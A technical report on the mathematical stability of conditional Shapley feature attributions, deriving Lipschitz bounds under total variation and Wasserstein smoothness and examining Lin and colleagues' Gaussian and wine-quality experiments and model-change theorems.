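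The conditional value function is an average of the same kind, with the observed features as the decision, the unobserved features as the outcome and the model as the cost. In this notation, their Proposition 2.3 gives two sufficient conditions:

- If the distribution is smooth in total variation with constant $M$, and the model is continuous, bounded by $B$ and $L$-Lipschitz in the observed features, then $v(S)$ has Lipschitz constant $L + 2BM$.
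- If the distribution is smooth in Wasserstein distance with constant $K$, and the model is $L$-Lipschitz in all its features, then $v(S)$ has Lipschitz constant $L(1 + K)$.

The first constant is the one in Lin and colleagues' Lemma 3. The second comes from the same split into two parts, with a new bound for the part in which only the distribution changes. There, every coupling satisfies

$$\bigl|\mathbb{E}\,g(U) - \mathbb{E}\,g(U')\bigr| \le \mathbb{E}\,|g(U) - g(U')| \le L\,\mathbb{E}\,\lVert U - U' \rVert_2,$$

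where $g$ is the model with its observed inputs held fixed. The cheapest coupling brings the right-hand side down to $L$ times the Wasserstein distance, which is at most $LK\,\lVert x_S - x'_S \rVert_2$. *Geometry of Drifting MDPs with Path-Integral Stability Certificates* (2026) uses the same inequality for sequential decision problems whose rules drift over time.

Cotrina and colleagues assume that decisions and outcomes lie in bounded sets, but this argument requires only finite averages, so it also covers Gaussian features. Directly comparing the completed inputs $(x_S, U)$ and $(x'_S, U')$ avoids the split, and with it the unrealistic inputs in Lin and colleagues' proof. Both completed inputs are realistic, and the average distance between them is at most $(1 + K)\,\lVert x_S - x'_S \rVert_2$ under the coupling that minimizes it. The constant $L$ then has to hold only between inputs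 in the support.

The step from the value function to the attributions is the same as in Theorem 1, which gives

$$\lVert \phi(x) - \phi(x') \rVert_2 \le 2\sqrt d\,L(1 + K)\,\lVert x - x' \rVert_2.$$

The bound $B$ no longer appears, so the guarantee extends to linear models, whose predictions have no upper limit.

A stability constant for individuals also limits how much average attributions change when the population changes. *Reliable Explanations or Random Noise?* proves that if the attributions have Lipschitz constant $C$, their averages over two populations $P$ and $P'$ differ by at most $C\,W(P, P')$. This bound assumes that the attribution method stays fixed. Re-estimating the conditional distributions from the new population can also change the attributions.

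Using Wasserstein distance does not help when the data contain a real jump. In the earlier example, a lender grants larger loans above an income threshold. Even a tiny change in income that crosses the threshold moves 40 per cent of the probability from low to high debt, so $K$ is infinite under Wasserstein distance too.

### Which condition a guarantee needs

Both distances have a second definition, known as the dual form, as the largest difference in averages over a class of functions:

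$$2\,d_{TV}(P, P') = \sup_{|g| \le 1} \bigl(\mathbb{E}_P\,g - \mathbb{E}_{P'}\,g\bigr), \qquad W(P, P') = \sup_{\mathrm{Lip}(g) \le 1} \bigl(\mathbb{E}_P\,g - \mathbb{E}_{P'}\,g\bigr).$$

The first class contains every function with values between −1 and 1, including those with jumps. The second contains every function with Lipschitz constant at most 1, including unbounded ones. The formula for $W$ comes from the Kantorovich–Rubinstein theorem.

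The dual forms show that each smoothness condition is necessary for its own class of models. If a model uses only the unobserved features, $f(x) = g(x_{\bar S})$, then $v(S)$ is the conditional mean of $g$. If one constant $C$ bounds how fast $v(S)$ changes with $x_S$ for every $g$ between −1 and 1, taking the supremum over $g$ gives $2\,d_{TV} \le C\,\lVert x_S - x'_S \rVert_2$, so total variation smoothness holds with $M = C/2$. If $C$ instead bounds this rate for every $g$ with Lipschitz constant 1, Wasserstein smoothness holds with $K = C$.

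With two features, this carries over to the attributions. If $f(x) = g(x_2)$, then $v(\{2\}) = v(D)$, and the Shapley formula reduces to

$$\phi_1 = \tfrac12\bigl(v(\{1\}) - v(\emptyset)\bigr).$$

Any instability in $v(\{1\})$ therefore appears in the attribution of feature 1 at half the size.

A model with a step shows why the total variation condition still matters. Let $f$ be 1 when $x_2 \ge 0$ and 0 otherwise, and let the features be standardized and Gaussian with correlation $\rho > 0$. Then

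$$v(\{1\}) = \Phi\!\left(\frac{\rho x_1}{\sqrt{1 - \rho^2}}\right),$$

whose steepest slope is $0.40\,\rho/\sqrt{1-\rho^2}$, exactly the smallest valid $M$ for these features. For models with steps, such as decision trees, the divergence of $M$ as $\rho$ approaches 1 therefore reflects real instability. Wasserstein smoothness gives no guarantee here because the model has no finite $L$.

For a bounded Lipschitz model, both conditions may hold, and one can use whichever gives the smaller constant:

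$$K_v = L + \min(LK,\; 2BM).$$

The Wasserstein term is smaller when the model slopes gently, and the total variation term is smaller when the model is steep enough. These guarantees cover whole classes of models, so a particular model, such as a constant one, can be stable even when both conditions fail.

### The constant K for Gaussian features

The Gaussian results below are original derivations and do not appear in the papers by Lin and colleagues or Cotrina and colleagues. As before, changing the observed features by $\delta$ shifts the conditional mean of the unobserved ones by $A\delta$, where $A$ is the regression matrix, and leaves their conditional covariance the same. One can therefore draw both sets of unobserved values with the same noise $\varepsilon$:

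$$U = m + \varepsilon, \qquad U' = m' + \varepsilon, \qquad U - U' = m - m' = A\delta.$$

Every draw moves by exactly $\lVert A\delta \rVert_2$, so the Wasserstein distance is at most that. It cannot be smaller, because the average distance between $U$ and $U'$ is at least the distance between their means. Hence

$$W = \lVert A\delta \rVert_2, \qquad K = \max_S\, \lVert \Sigma_{\bar S S}\Sigma_{SS}^{-1} \rVert_2,$$

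where the matrix norm is the largest factor by which $A$ can lengthen a vector. Unlike $M$, this constant does not depend on the conditional covariance, so it need not diverge when the conditional distribution becomes narrow.

Using the same noise also improves the stability bound. The completed inputs $(x_S, U)$ and $(x'_S, U')$ differ by $\delta$ in the observed features and $A\delta$ in the others, so by Pythagoras' theorem

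$$|v_x(S) - v_{x'}(S)| \le L\sqrt{\lVert\delta\rVert_2^2 + \lVert A\delta\rVert_2^2} \le L\sqrt{1 + K^2}\;\lVert\delta\rVert_2.$$

At $K = 1$ this reduces the constant from $2L$ to about $1.41L$. No smaller constant works for every $L$-Lipschitz model, because a linear model whose coefficients point in the direction $(\delta, A\delta)$ attains the bound. For other distributions, the square-root form requires a limit on the root-mean-square distance that probability mass moves, which can be larger than the average distance.

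### When K is small and when it is large

The table shows how $K$ depends on the structure of the correlations. All features are standardized, and $\rho$ is positive.

| Features | Observed | Norm of $A$ | Value at $\rho = 0.99$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| One pair with correlation $\rho$ | $x_1$ | $\rho$ | 0.99 |
| Ten features, every pair with correlation $\rho$ | $x_1$ | $3\rho$ | 2.97 |
| $x_1$, $x_2$ and their rescaled difference | $x_1, x_2$ | $1/\sqrt{1-\rho}$ | 10 |

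For one pair, $K$ never exceeds 1, and the Lipschitz constant of $v(S)$ never exceeds $\sqrt2\,L$. This is the case in which $M$ diverges.

If one observed feature has correlation $\rho$ with each of $d - 1$ others, a unit change in it shifts each of their means by $\rho$, for a combined shift of Euclidean length $\rho\sqrt{d-1}$. A model can respond to the whole shift. For example, with $\rho = 0.9$ and 100 unobserved features, a linear model that gives each unobserved feature a coefficient of 0.1 has $L = 1$, but its expected prediction rises by 9 when the observed feature rises by 1. If every pair of features has the same correlation, the subset containing only one observed feature determines $K$ whenever $\rho$ is above about 0.41. At lower correlations, observing several features can give a larger norm.

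In the third row, $x_1$ and $x_2$ might be an applicant's income this year and last year, and $x_3$ the standardized change between them:

$$x_3 = \frac{x_1 - x_2}{\sqrt{2(1-\rho)}}.$$

At $\rho = 0.99$ the denominator is 0.14, so small differences between the two incomes become large values of $x_3$. The coefficients are about 7.1 and −7.1, and their norm is 10. At $\rho = 0.9999$ the norm is 100.

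This example overstates the instability in one respect. Because $x_3$ is an exact function of the incomes, two real applicants with different incomes must also differ in $x_3$, which increases the distance between their inputs. $v(\{1,2\})$ equals $f(x)$, so it changes by at most $L$ times that distance. But if independent noise makes up 1 per cent of the variance of $x_3$, two real applicants can have different incomes and the same $x_3$, and the norm is still 9.95.

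Checking every subset is impractical when there are many features, but two eigenvalues again give a bound. Let $l$ and $h$ be the smallest and largest eigenvalues of $\Sigma$, and let $u$ be any nonzero vector that is zero outside $S$. The unobserved entries of $\Sigma u$ equal $A$ times its observed entries. They are also perpendicular to $u$, so the ratio of their length to that of the observed entries is at most the tangent of the angle between $u$ and $\Sigma u$. The largest possible tangent gives

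$$K \le \frac{h - l}{2\sqrt{hl}}.$$

This bound on $K$ is exact for some covariance matrices but can be very loose. For a single pair of standardized features with correlation $\rho$, it equals $\rho/\sqrt{1-\rho^2}$. At $\rho = 0.99$, the bound is 7.0, while the true $K$ is 0.99.

$K$ also depends on the units. Recording debt in pounds instead of thousands of pounds multiplies the coefficient from regressing debt on income by 1,000 and divides the model's coefficient on debt by 1,000. $L$ and $K$ are therefore comparable between data sets only after standardization.

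### When the support moves

Observing a feature can change which values of the others are possible. Suppose a lender caps debt at the applicant's income, and debt is uniformly distributed between zero and the cap. When the income rises from $a$ to $a'$, the optimal transport plan stretches the interval and moves the probability by $(a' - a)/2$ on average, so a constant of 1/2 is enough when income is the observed feature. The total variation distance between the two debt distributions is $1 - a/a'$. If incomes can be arbitrarily close to zero, no finite $M$ works for total variation, because doubling even a tiny income changes the distribution by 1/2.

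Cotrina and colleagues study uniform distributions on convex regions that move with $x$. They prove that if the region always has positive volume and its position changes at a limited rate, the distribution is locally smooth in total variation, with a constant inversely proportional to the volume. The debt example is one such case, where the volume is the length of the interval.

A region without volume can move smoothly and still violate the total variation condition. In Example 4.2 of Cotrina and colleagues, one unobserved feature copies the observed one and another is independent and uniform, so the region is a vertical line segment at horizontal position $x$. If $x$ changes even slightly, the old and new segments share no points, so the total variation distance is 1, but the Wasserstein distance is only the length of the move. Cotrina and colleagues prove local Wasserstein smoothness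 whenever the region is convex, moves at a limited rate and keeps the same dimension. They extend both results to non-uniform distributions with positive, smoothly varying densities, such as Gaussians truncated to the region.

If the dimension changes, even Wasserstein smoothness can fail. In their Example 2.6, $x$ lies between 0 and 1, and the outcome $(y_1, y_2)$ is uniform on the trapezoid with corners

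$$(0, 0), \quad (1, 0), \quad (1, x), \quad (x^{1/4}, x).$$

The region moves smoothly, in the sense that changing $x$ by 0.01 leaves every point of the new region within 0.01 of the old one, and vice versa. For the model $f = y_1$, which has Lipschitz constant 1, the average prediction is

$$v = \frac{3 - \sqrt x}{6 - 3x^{1/4}}.$$

| $x$ | Average prediction | Average rate of change from $x = 0$ |
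|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5000 | – |
| 0.0001 | 0.5246 | 246 |
| 0.00000001 | 0.5025 | about 250,000 |

The rate grows without limit as $x$ approaches 0, so no finite $K$ exists. The trapezoid is a line segment at $x = 0$ and a thin rectangle with a triangle missing on the left just above zero. At $x = 0.0001$ the rectangle is 0.0001 high, but the missing triangle is 5 per cent of the rectangle's area. A uniform distribution depends on shares of area, so the missing triangle shifts the average noticeably even though the region has hardly moved. An analyst who checks only that the range of possible values changes smoothly would miss this shift.

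### Continuity and domination

*Reliable Explanations or Random Noise?* lists weaker conditions that prevent jumps in conditional SHAP attributions but do not limit how fast the attributions change. The continuity condition requires a continuous model and, for every subset $S$, a conditional expectation $\mathbb{E}[f(X) \mid X_S = x_S]$ that varies continuously with $x_S$. Each attribution is a finite weighted sum of these expectations, so $\phi(x + \delta)$ approaches $\phi(x)$ as $\delta$ goes to zero. The trapezoid example meets this condition, although its average prediction has no finite Lipschitz constant.

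According to the paper, continuity can fail if the data are truncated or discretized, if the conditional distribution comes from a finite sample, or if a feature has an atom, meaning a single value with positive probability. Debt often has an atom at zero. Suppose the mean predicted default probability is 12 per cent among applicants with no debt, many of whom have no credit history, and 8 per cent among those with very small debts. Then $v(\{\text{debt}\})$ falls by 4 percentage points when debt rises from zero to a very small amount.

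Continuity does not require conditional densities. Copied features have none, yet $v(\{1\})$ is continuous whenever the model is.

Let $Z(\delta)$ be the change in the attributions caused by random input noise $\delta$. Even if $Z(\delta)$ tends to zero as the noise shrinks, its average may not, because increasingly rare noise values could cause increasingly large changes. The domination condition rules this out by requiring a function $g$ with a finite average such that $Z(\delta) \le g(\delta)$ for all $\delta$. If the attributions have Lipschitz constant $C$, then $g(\delta) = C\,\lVert\delta\rVert_2$ works whenever the noise has a finite average size.

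Domination holds for bounded models even when $v(S)$ has jumps, which the paper argues can make it fail. If the predictions span a range $R$, every attribution lies between $-R$ and $R$, so the whole vector can change by at most $2R\sqrt d$, and that constant can serve as $g$. The paper uses a constant in the same way for permutation importance, which scores a feature by how much shuffling its values increases the model's error. For classifiers, then, only continuity needs checking.

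## Testing the stability bound on Gaussian data

Theorem 1 guarantees that when an input moves a distance $\delta$, its attributions move by at most $\delta$ times a constant, the guaranteed slope. Lin and colleagues compared this slope with the changes they measured on simulated data. They used Gaussian features and logistic regression, for which $M$ and $L$ are easy to compute.

### The four-feature experiment

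The simulated data have four standardized Gaussian features. Features 1 and 2 have correlation $\rho$, while features 3 and 4 are independent of each other and of the first two. Each label is 1 with probability $\sigma(5x_1 + 3x_3 + x_4)$, so feature 2 has no direct effect on the label. Lin and colleagues trained a logistic regression on 500 samples and explained its predictions for 50 test inputs, before and after perturbing them.

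The authors generated 50 perturbations in random directions at each of 50 sizes between 0 and 2 and applied each one to every test input, which gave 2,500 pairs of explanations. They recorded the largest change in the attributions at each size and drew a line bounding these maxima. The slope of this line is the measured counterpart of the guaranteed slope. For baseline removal they replaced unobserved features with zeros, and for marginal and conditional removal they averaged the predictions over 20,000 samples from the exact Gaussian distributions.

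The measured changes stayed within the theoretical bound for all three kinds of removal, and they were larger for conditional removal than for the other two. Lin and colleagues then varied two settings:

- They multiplied the trained coefficients, and therefore $L$, by factors $\alpha$ from 0.05 to 2. The measured slopes rose in proportion to $\alpha$.
- They raised $\rho$ from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.25. The measured slope for conditional removal rose with it, as the formula for $M$ suggests.

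They found similar results for leave-one-out, the Banzhaf value, RISE and LIME. RISE averages $v(S)$ over the subsets that contain a feature, and LIME fits a weighted linear regression to the values of $v$.

The error from random draws raises the line's intercept but does not change its slope. The intercept was zero for baseline removal, which needs no draws. For marginal and conditional removal, it shrank as the number of draws grew, and it tended to be smaller for conditional removal. Lin and colleagues suggest that this is because conditional distributions vary less, which is true here. At $\rho = 1$, observing feature 2 determines feature 1, which has the largest coefficient, whereas marginal removal still draws feature 1 at random.

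Theorem 1 has a proof, so the experiment could have contradicted it only by exposing a mistake in the proof or the code. The experiment is mainly useful for showing how loose the bound is, but much of the tested range is uninformative even about that. Because the predictions are probabilities, the four attributions together can never move by more than 4. The guaranteed slope is 5.9, so the bound exceeds 4 for every perturbation larger than 0.68. The bound would therefore hold over about two thirds of the range however unstable the attributions were.

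### The guaranteed slopes

The label coefficients give $L \approx 1.48$ and, as before, a guaranteed slope of $4L \approx 5.9$ for marginal removal.

For conditional removal with output bound $B = 1$, the slope is $4(L + 2M)$. $M$ has the same value as for a single correlated pair because the other two features are independent. Wasserstein smoothness gives $4L\sqrt{1 + K^2}$ for Gaussian features, and here $K = \rho$. The table also includes a sharper total variation bound, $4(L + M)$, which uses the exact Gaussian constant for $M$ and half the model's output range instead of $B$.

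| $\rho$ | Marginal | Conditional, published $M$ | Conditional, exact $M$ and half-range | Conditional, $K$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5.9 | 5.9 | 5.9 | 5.9 |
| 0.25 | 5.9 | 8.8 | 6.3 | 6.1 |
| 0.5 | 5.9 | 10.5 | 6.8 | 6.6 |
| 0.75 | 5.9 | 13.3 | 7.7 | 7.4 |
| 0.9 | 5.9 | 18.2 | 9.2 | 8.0 |
| 1 | 5.9 | infinite | infinite | 8.4 |

At $\rho = 0.9$, the guarantee for conditional removal is three times as weak as the marginal one with the published $M$, but with $K$ it is never more than 41 per cent weaker. Most of the apparent weakening from conditioning in this experiment therefore comes from using $M$ instead of $K$ in the bound.

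These slopes were calculated for this report from the label coefficients. Lin and colleagues' bounds use the trained coefficients, which differ because the model was fitted to only 500 random labels. At $\rho = 1$ the difference could be substantial even with unlimited data, because features 1 and 2 are identical and the data determine only the sum of their coefficients. For example, the coefficients $(2.5, 2.5, 3, 1)$ fit exactly as well as $(5, 0, 3, 1)$, but they lower the guaranteed marginal slope from 5.9 to 4.7.

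### Why the measured slopes are smaller

Lin and colleagues give two likely reasons for the gap between the measured and guaranteed slopes: $L$ is a global constant, set by the steepest part of the model, and $M$ is loose, since it is infinite at $\rho = 1$ although the measured changes are finite. *Probabilistic Stability Guarantees for Feature Attributions* (2025) makes the first point about a different family of certificates, which it calls conservative because they use a global Lipschitz constant to cover local perturbations.

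The global constant cannot fully explain why the bound is loose. When $\alpha = 0.05$, the coefficients are so small that the sigmoid is almost a straight line over the data, with a slope close to its maximum of 1/4. The local and global constants are then nearly equal, and the marginal attribution of feature $i$ is approximately $\alpha\beta_i x_i/4$. Feature 1's attribution changes fastest, by $1.25\alpha$ per unit of $x_1$. The bound is $5.9\alpha$, which is still 4.7 times that rate.

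The $2\sqrt d$ in Theorem 1 accounts for a factor of 4, because it allows for a worst case that never occurs in a linear model. The remaining factor of 1.18 is the ratio of the norm of the coefficient vector to the largest coefficient. Lin and colleagues propose replacing $L$ with local constants in future work, but this would leave both factors in place.

The same approximation also accounts for their findings about $\rho$. The conditional attributions of the correlated pair are

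$$\phi_1 \approx 1.25\,\alpha\left(x_1 - \frac{\rho}{2}x_2\right), \qquad \phi_2 \approx 1.25\,\alpha\,\frac{\rho}{2}\,x_2,$$

and their largest possible rate of change is $1.29\alpha$ at $\rho = 0.5$, $1.39\alpha$ at $\rho = 0.9$ and $1.43\alpha$ at $\rho = 1$. Conditional removal is therefore less stable than marginal removal under these perturbations, and increasingly so as $\rho$ rises, but the difference never exceeds 14 per cent.

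### Perturbations that leave the support

Except where they vary the correlation, Lin and colleagues set $\rho = 1$, so $x_1 = x_2$ in every real input. A random perturbation almost always changes the two features by different amounts, so nearly all the perturbed inputs lie outside the support. For perturbations of size 1, the root-mean-square difference between the two features is 0.71. The paper's theory, however, assumes that every explained input lies inside the support.

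When $\rho = 1$, the data do not determine the conditional distributions at inputs that cannot occur. One can extend the Gaussian formulas to these inputs by taking the limit as $\rho$ approaches 1, but the results still describe impossible cases. This affects the comparison between the two value functions. The table gives the largest rates of change at $\rho = 1$ in the linear approximation, divided by $\alpha$.

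| Inputs compared | Marginal | Conditional |
|---|---|---|
| All inputs | 1.25 | 1.43 |
| Only inputs with $x_1 = x_2$ | 0.88 | 0.75 |

Conditional attributions are more stable than marginal ones between inputs that can occur. On the support, marginal attribution gives feature 1 the pair's whole contribution, while conditional attribution divides it equally, and two equal changes have a smaller Euclidean length than a single change with the same total. If the trained coefficients were $(2.5, 2.5, 3, 1)$, the rates over all inputs would be 0.75 for marginal and 1.25 for conditional, and both would be 0.75 on the support. With either set of coefficients, conditional removal looks worse only because the test includes inputs that cannot occur.

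A correlation slightly below 1 avoids the formal problem because the support is then the whole space, but most of the perturbed inputs are still implausible. At $\rho = 0.99$, the difference between the two features has a standard deviation of 0.14, so a gap of 0.71 is five standard deviations from the mean. Comparing pairs of simulated inputs that happen to lie close together would better test how similarly a method treats similar real cases.

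### What Gaussian features cannot reveal

Gaussian conditional means are linear, so a test on Gaussian data cannot include cases where the dependence between features is steep in one region and flat in another.

Data with two clusters behave in this way. Suppose half of the points lie around $(1, 1)$ and half around $(-1, -1)$, and that within each cluster the two features are independent Gaussians with standard deviation 0.2. Observing $x_1$ helps to predict $x_2$ only by indicating the cluster. The log ratio of the two cluster densities at $x_1$ is

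$$\frac{(x_1 + 1)^2 - (x_1 - 1)^2}{2 \times 0.2^2} = 50\,x_1,$$

so the probability of the upper cluster is $p = \sigma(50x_1)$. The conditional mean of $x_2$ is 1 with probability $p$ and −1 otherwise, which averages to

$$\mathbb{E}[X_2 \mid X_1 = x_1] = 2p - 1 = \tanh(25\,x_1).$$

Its slope at zero is 25. Each feature has variance 1.04 and their covariance is 1, so for a Gaussian with the same covariance matrix the slope is $1/1.04 \approx 0.96$ everywhere.

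| $x_1$ | Mean of $x_2$, two clusters | Mean of $x_2$, matching Gaussian |
|---|---|---|
| −0.05 | −0.85 | −0.05 |
| 0.05 | 0.85 | 0.05 |
| 0.5 | 1.00 | 0.48 |
| 1 | 1.00 | 0.96 |
| 1.5 | 1.00 | 1.44 |

Inside a cluster, where almost all the data lie, $x_1$ gives practically no further information about $x_2$, but the Gaussian's conditional mean of $x_2$ keeps rising. Between the clusters, that mean changes far too slowly. The constants differ as a result, with $K = 25$ and $M \approx 12.5$ for the clusters, but $K = 0.96$ and an exact $M$ of 1.37 for the matching Gaussian.

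A guarantee based on the matching Gaussian can therefore be false. For the model $f = x_2$, which has $L = 1$, the Gaussian version of the Wasserstein bound gives a slope of $2\sqrt2 \times \sqrt{1 + 0.96^2} \approx 3.9$. If $x_1$ moves from −0.05 to 0.05 while $x_2$ stays the same, this bound allows the attributions to change by at most 0.39. But the true conditional attribution of feature 1 is $\tfrac12\tanh(25x_1)$, which rises by 0.85, and that of feature 2 falls by the same amount, so the attributions change by 1.2 in Euclidean norm.

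This violation would be very rare in practice, since only about three points in a million have $x_1$ within 0.1 of zero. With wider clusters, the effect is smaller but more common. If their standard deviation is 0.5, the slope at zero is 4, compared with 0.8 for the matching Gaussian. About 6 per cent of the data have $x_1$ within 0.25 of zero, where the slope is at least 1.7.

Software for conditional attribution comes with similar warnings about the accuracy of Gaussian estimates. *shapr* (2025), on a package for R and Python, presents the Gaussian assumption as natural for "well-behaved unimodal data" (data with a single peak). *A Comparative Study of Methods for Estimating Conditional Shapley Values* (2023) notes that methods assuming a particular distribution can be very accurate when the assumption is right but heavily biased when it is wrong.

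Gaussian simulations hide this weakness. *Computing Conditional Shapley Values Using Tabular Foundation Models* compares estimation methods on eight simulated Gaussian features and acknowledges that methods that assume Gaussian or nearly Gaussian data have an inherent advantage. These methods were notably less accurate when the simulation used a Burr distribution, which is typically skewed, instead of a Gaussian.

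Some non-Gaussian simulations also have known conditional distributions. *Synthetic Benchmarks for Scientific Research in Explainable Machine Learning* (Liu, Khandagale and colleagues, 2021) provides test data drawn from mixtures of Gaussians and from discrete distributions. For a mixture, one updates the probability of each cluster given $x_S$ and applies the Gaussian formula within each cluster, as in the example above. Repeating the stability experiment on clustered data would therefore not require estimating the conditional distribution.

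### The wine-quality test

The true conditional distribution is unknown for real data, so a test of conditional attributions needs a substitute. Lin and colleagues used the white-wine data described earlier, where the task is to predict from 11 features whether a wine's quality rating is above 6. As the substitute, they trained a conditional variational autoencoder, a neural network that generates plausible values for the unobserved features from random noise and the observed features.

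The classifiers were networks with three hidden layers, trained at five strengths of weight decay, from none to 0.01. With only 11 features, the authors could evaluate all 2,048 subsets for each of 500 test wines, using 250 draws per subset for marginal and conditional removal. The baseline was the smallest value of each feature in the training set. They perturbed each wine in 10 random directions at sizes of 0.1, 0.5, 1 and 2. The stabilizing effect of weight decay described earlier appeared at all four sizes.

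This supports the use of weight decay more than it supports Theorem 1, because without a known $M$ the theorem gives no specific slope to compare with the conditional results. Part of the decrease may reflect sampling error. The standard error of a mean of 250 probabilities can be as large as 3 percentage points, which matters most for the smallest perturbations. A smoother network's predictions vary less between draws, so weight decay would reduce this error too.

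The conditional results also describe the autoencoder's distribution, which may be smoother than the wines' distribution. Its layers are continuous functions, so the values it generates change continuously with the observed features even if the real distribution jumps. Between two well-separated clusters it would have almost no training data, and its slope there would depend largely on its architecture and training. The random perturbations make this worse because they ignore the correlations between the wine's features and can produce combinations unlike any real wine. Lin and colleagues' image experiments do not resolve this, because they used only baseline removal.

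Liu and colleagues took the opposite approach with the wine data. They replaced the 11 features with simulated Gaussian ones that have the same covariance matrix, and gave each simulated wine a quality score based on the real wines nearest to it. This makes the conditional distributions exact, but only for the simulated wines. To check how closely the simulated data matched the real data, they compared each feature's two distributions using the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which runs from 0 for identical distributions to 1. The average was 0.20, which they considered a good fit. They also found that models trained on the real and simulated data received similar explanations.

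Neither check directly compares the conditional distributions. In the two-cluster example, a simulation could match the covariance matrix and even the exact distribution of each feature, and still get the conditional mean wrong. With a Gaussian copula, $x_2$ would keep rising with $x_1$ inside each cluster, where the real features are independent. Liu and colleagues accept that their synthetic data almost certainly still differ from real data, and describe using them as a trade-off between realism and knowing the right answer.

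## What happens when the model changes

When a bank retrains its loan-default model, the new model may make nearly the same predictions but use the features differently. An applicant rejected under both models could then receive different reasons for the rejection. The input $x$ stays fixed while the model changes from $f$ to $f'$, and whether the attributions change depends largely on the value function.

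### Two programs for the same function

The simplest case is two models that return the same output for every possible input and differ only in their internal workings. Baseline, marginal and conditional Shapley values depend on the model only through its outputs, so each method gives both models the same attributions. This property is called implementation invariance.

*On marginal feature attributions of tree-based models* shows that path-dependent TreeSHAP, a popular and fast algorithm for decision trees, can rank the features differently for two trees that compute the same function. When a tree splits on an unobserved feature, the algorithm averages the two branches, weighting each by the share of training data that went down it. The attributions therefore depend on the order of the splits.

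For example, let $f = x_1x_2$ with two binary features, and suppose $(1,1)$, $(1,0)$, $(0,1)$ and $(0,0)$ make up 40, 20, 10 and 30 per cent of the data. A tree can compute $f$ by splitting on either feature first. The table gives the attributions at $(1,1)$.

| Method | $\phi_1$ | $\phi_2$ |
|---|---|---|
| Path-dependent TreeSHAP, $x_1$ split first | 0.33 | 0.27 |
| Path-dependent TreeSHAP, $x_2$ split first | 0.15 | 0.45 |
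| Marginal | 0.25 | 0.35 |
| Conditional | 0.23 | 0.37 |

The first tree uses the conditional value for $\{1\}$ and the marginal value for $\{2\}$, and the second tree does the reverse.

### The largest gap between two models

Now suppose that the models give different outputs for some inputs. For a region $\mathcal A$ of the input space, let $G(\mathcal A)$ be the largest gap $|f(x) - f'(x)|$ in that region, and let $Q$ be the probability that a completed input $(x_S, X_{\bar S})$ falls in it. If neither model's output exceeds $B$ in absolute value, Lemma 4 of Lin and colleagues states that

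$$|v_f(S) - v_{f'}(S)| \le G(\mathcal A)\,Q + 2B\,(1 - Q).$$

The proof uses the fact that both models receive the same completed inputs, because the observed values have not changed. Their predictions differ by at most $G(\mathcal A)$ inside $\mathcal A$ and by at most $2B$ outside it.

Choosing $\mathcal A$ so that $Q = 1$ removes the second term. Conditional draws always produce inputs in the support $\mathcal X$, so Lemma 5 takes $\mathcal A = \mathcal X$. Baseline and marginal draws can produce inputs outside it, so Lemma 6 takes the whole input space. The Shapley formula then contributes the same factor as in Theorem 1, which gives Theorem 2:

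$$\lVert \phi(f,x) - \phi(f',x) \rVert_2 \le 2\sqrt d \times \begin{cases} G(\mathbb R^d) & \text{baseline or marginal} \\ G(\mathcal X) & \text{conditional.} \end{cases}$$

The theorem needs no Lipschitz constant and no smoothness assumption about the data. As with $B$ in Theorem 1, half the range of $f - f'$ can replace its largest absolute value.

Two models that agree throughout the support of the data distribution have identical conditional attributions, even if they disagree elsewhere. Lin and colleagues call this strong implementation invariance. Marginal attributions have only the weak form, which guarantees identical attributions only if the models agree everywhere. Researchers have used this to manipulate marginal attributions by changing how a model behaves outside the support.

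Lin and colleagues expect a compressed model to preserve the original's attributions if it is accurate, but accuracy on test data is not enough to guarantee this through Theorem 2. It measures a typical gap between the two models, while the theorem depends on the largest gap, which no finite test set can establish.

Another experiment tested large changes by replacing a trained network's weights with random ones, layer by layer from the output to the input. On the wine data, the correlation between the old and new Shapley attributions fell to about zero once the whole network was random. For Integrated Gradients, which uses the model's derivatives, it stayed near 0.5. This is a useful check that Shapley attributions reflect what the network has learned. Theorem 2 doesn't imply this result, because an upper bound on the change in attributions would also hold if they didn't change at all.

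### Swapping a feature for its near-copy

Lin and colleagues again used their four Gaussian features, in which features 1 and 2 have correlation $\rho$, to test Theorem 2. They compared two logistic models, one with coefficients $(5, 0, 3, 1)$ and the other with $(0, 5, 3, 1)$. At $\rho = 1$ the first two features are identical, so the models agree on all real inputs. The conditional attributions were almost the same for both models, while the baseline and marginal attributions could differ greatly. As $\rho$ fell, the advantage of the conditional version shrank.

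Theorem 2 explains only the result at $\rho = 1$. For any smaller correlation, the support of the Gaussian distribution is the whole space, and somewhere in it one model predicts nearly 0 and the other nearly 1. The largest gap between their predictions is then 1 for every kind of removal, so the bound is $2\sqrt4 = 4$, which is already the most these four attributions could change.

Lemma 4 does explain the rest, because it accounts for how often the models disagree. Suppose $\rho = 0.99$ and the input has $x_1 = x_2 = 1$. The two models' predictions differ by at most 0.30 in the region where $x_1$ and $x_2$ are within 0.25 of each other. When only $x_1$ is observed, 92 per cent of conditional draws fall in this region, but only 12 per cent of marginal draws do. The predictions are probabilities, so they differ by at most 1 anywhere, and 1 can replace $2B$ in the lemma. The bound on the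 change in $v(\{1\})$ is then 0.36 for conditional removal and 0.92 for marginal removal.

### Average changes over the data

Miroshnikov and colleagues measure both kinds of change by their root mean square over the data distribution, instead of by the worst case. They treat attribution as an operator, a map that takes a model as its input and returns the attributions as functions of the data. For conditional Shapley attributions they prove that

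$$\sqrt{\mathbb E\,\lVert \phi(f,X) - \phi(f',X) \rVert_2^2} \;\le\; \sqrt{\mathbb E\,\bigl(f(X) - f'(X)\bigr)^2}.$$

When averaged this way, the attributions change no more than the predictions do. The constant is 1 for any number of features, compared with $2\sqrt d$ in Theorem 2. The models don't have to be smooth or bounded, as long as their mean squared predictions are finite.

One way to see why is to reveal the features in a fixed order and track the expected value of $g = f - f'$ given the features revealed so far. The changes in this expectation are uncorrelated, because each has mean zero given the features already revealed. Their mean squares therefore add up to the variance of $g(X)$, which is at most the mean of $g(X)^2$. The Shapley value averages each feature's change over all orders, and averaging cannot increase the mean squared length of the vector of changes.

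A linear version of the experiment above can be solved exactly. Let $f = x_1$ and $f' = x_2$, where $x_1$ and $x_2$ are standardized Gaussian features. The table gives the root-mean-square difference between the two models.

| $\rho$ | Predictions | Conditional attributions | Marginal attributions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.41 | 1.41 | 1.41 |
| 0.5 | 1.00 | 0.94 | 1.41 |
| 0.9 | 0.45 | 0.34 | 1.41 |
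| 0.99 | 0.14 | 0.10 | 1.41 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 1.41 |

The conditional attributions converge along with the predictions, but the marginal ones stay equally far apart at every correlation because all the credit still goes to the feature each model uses.

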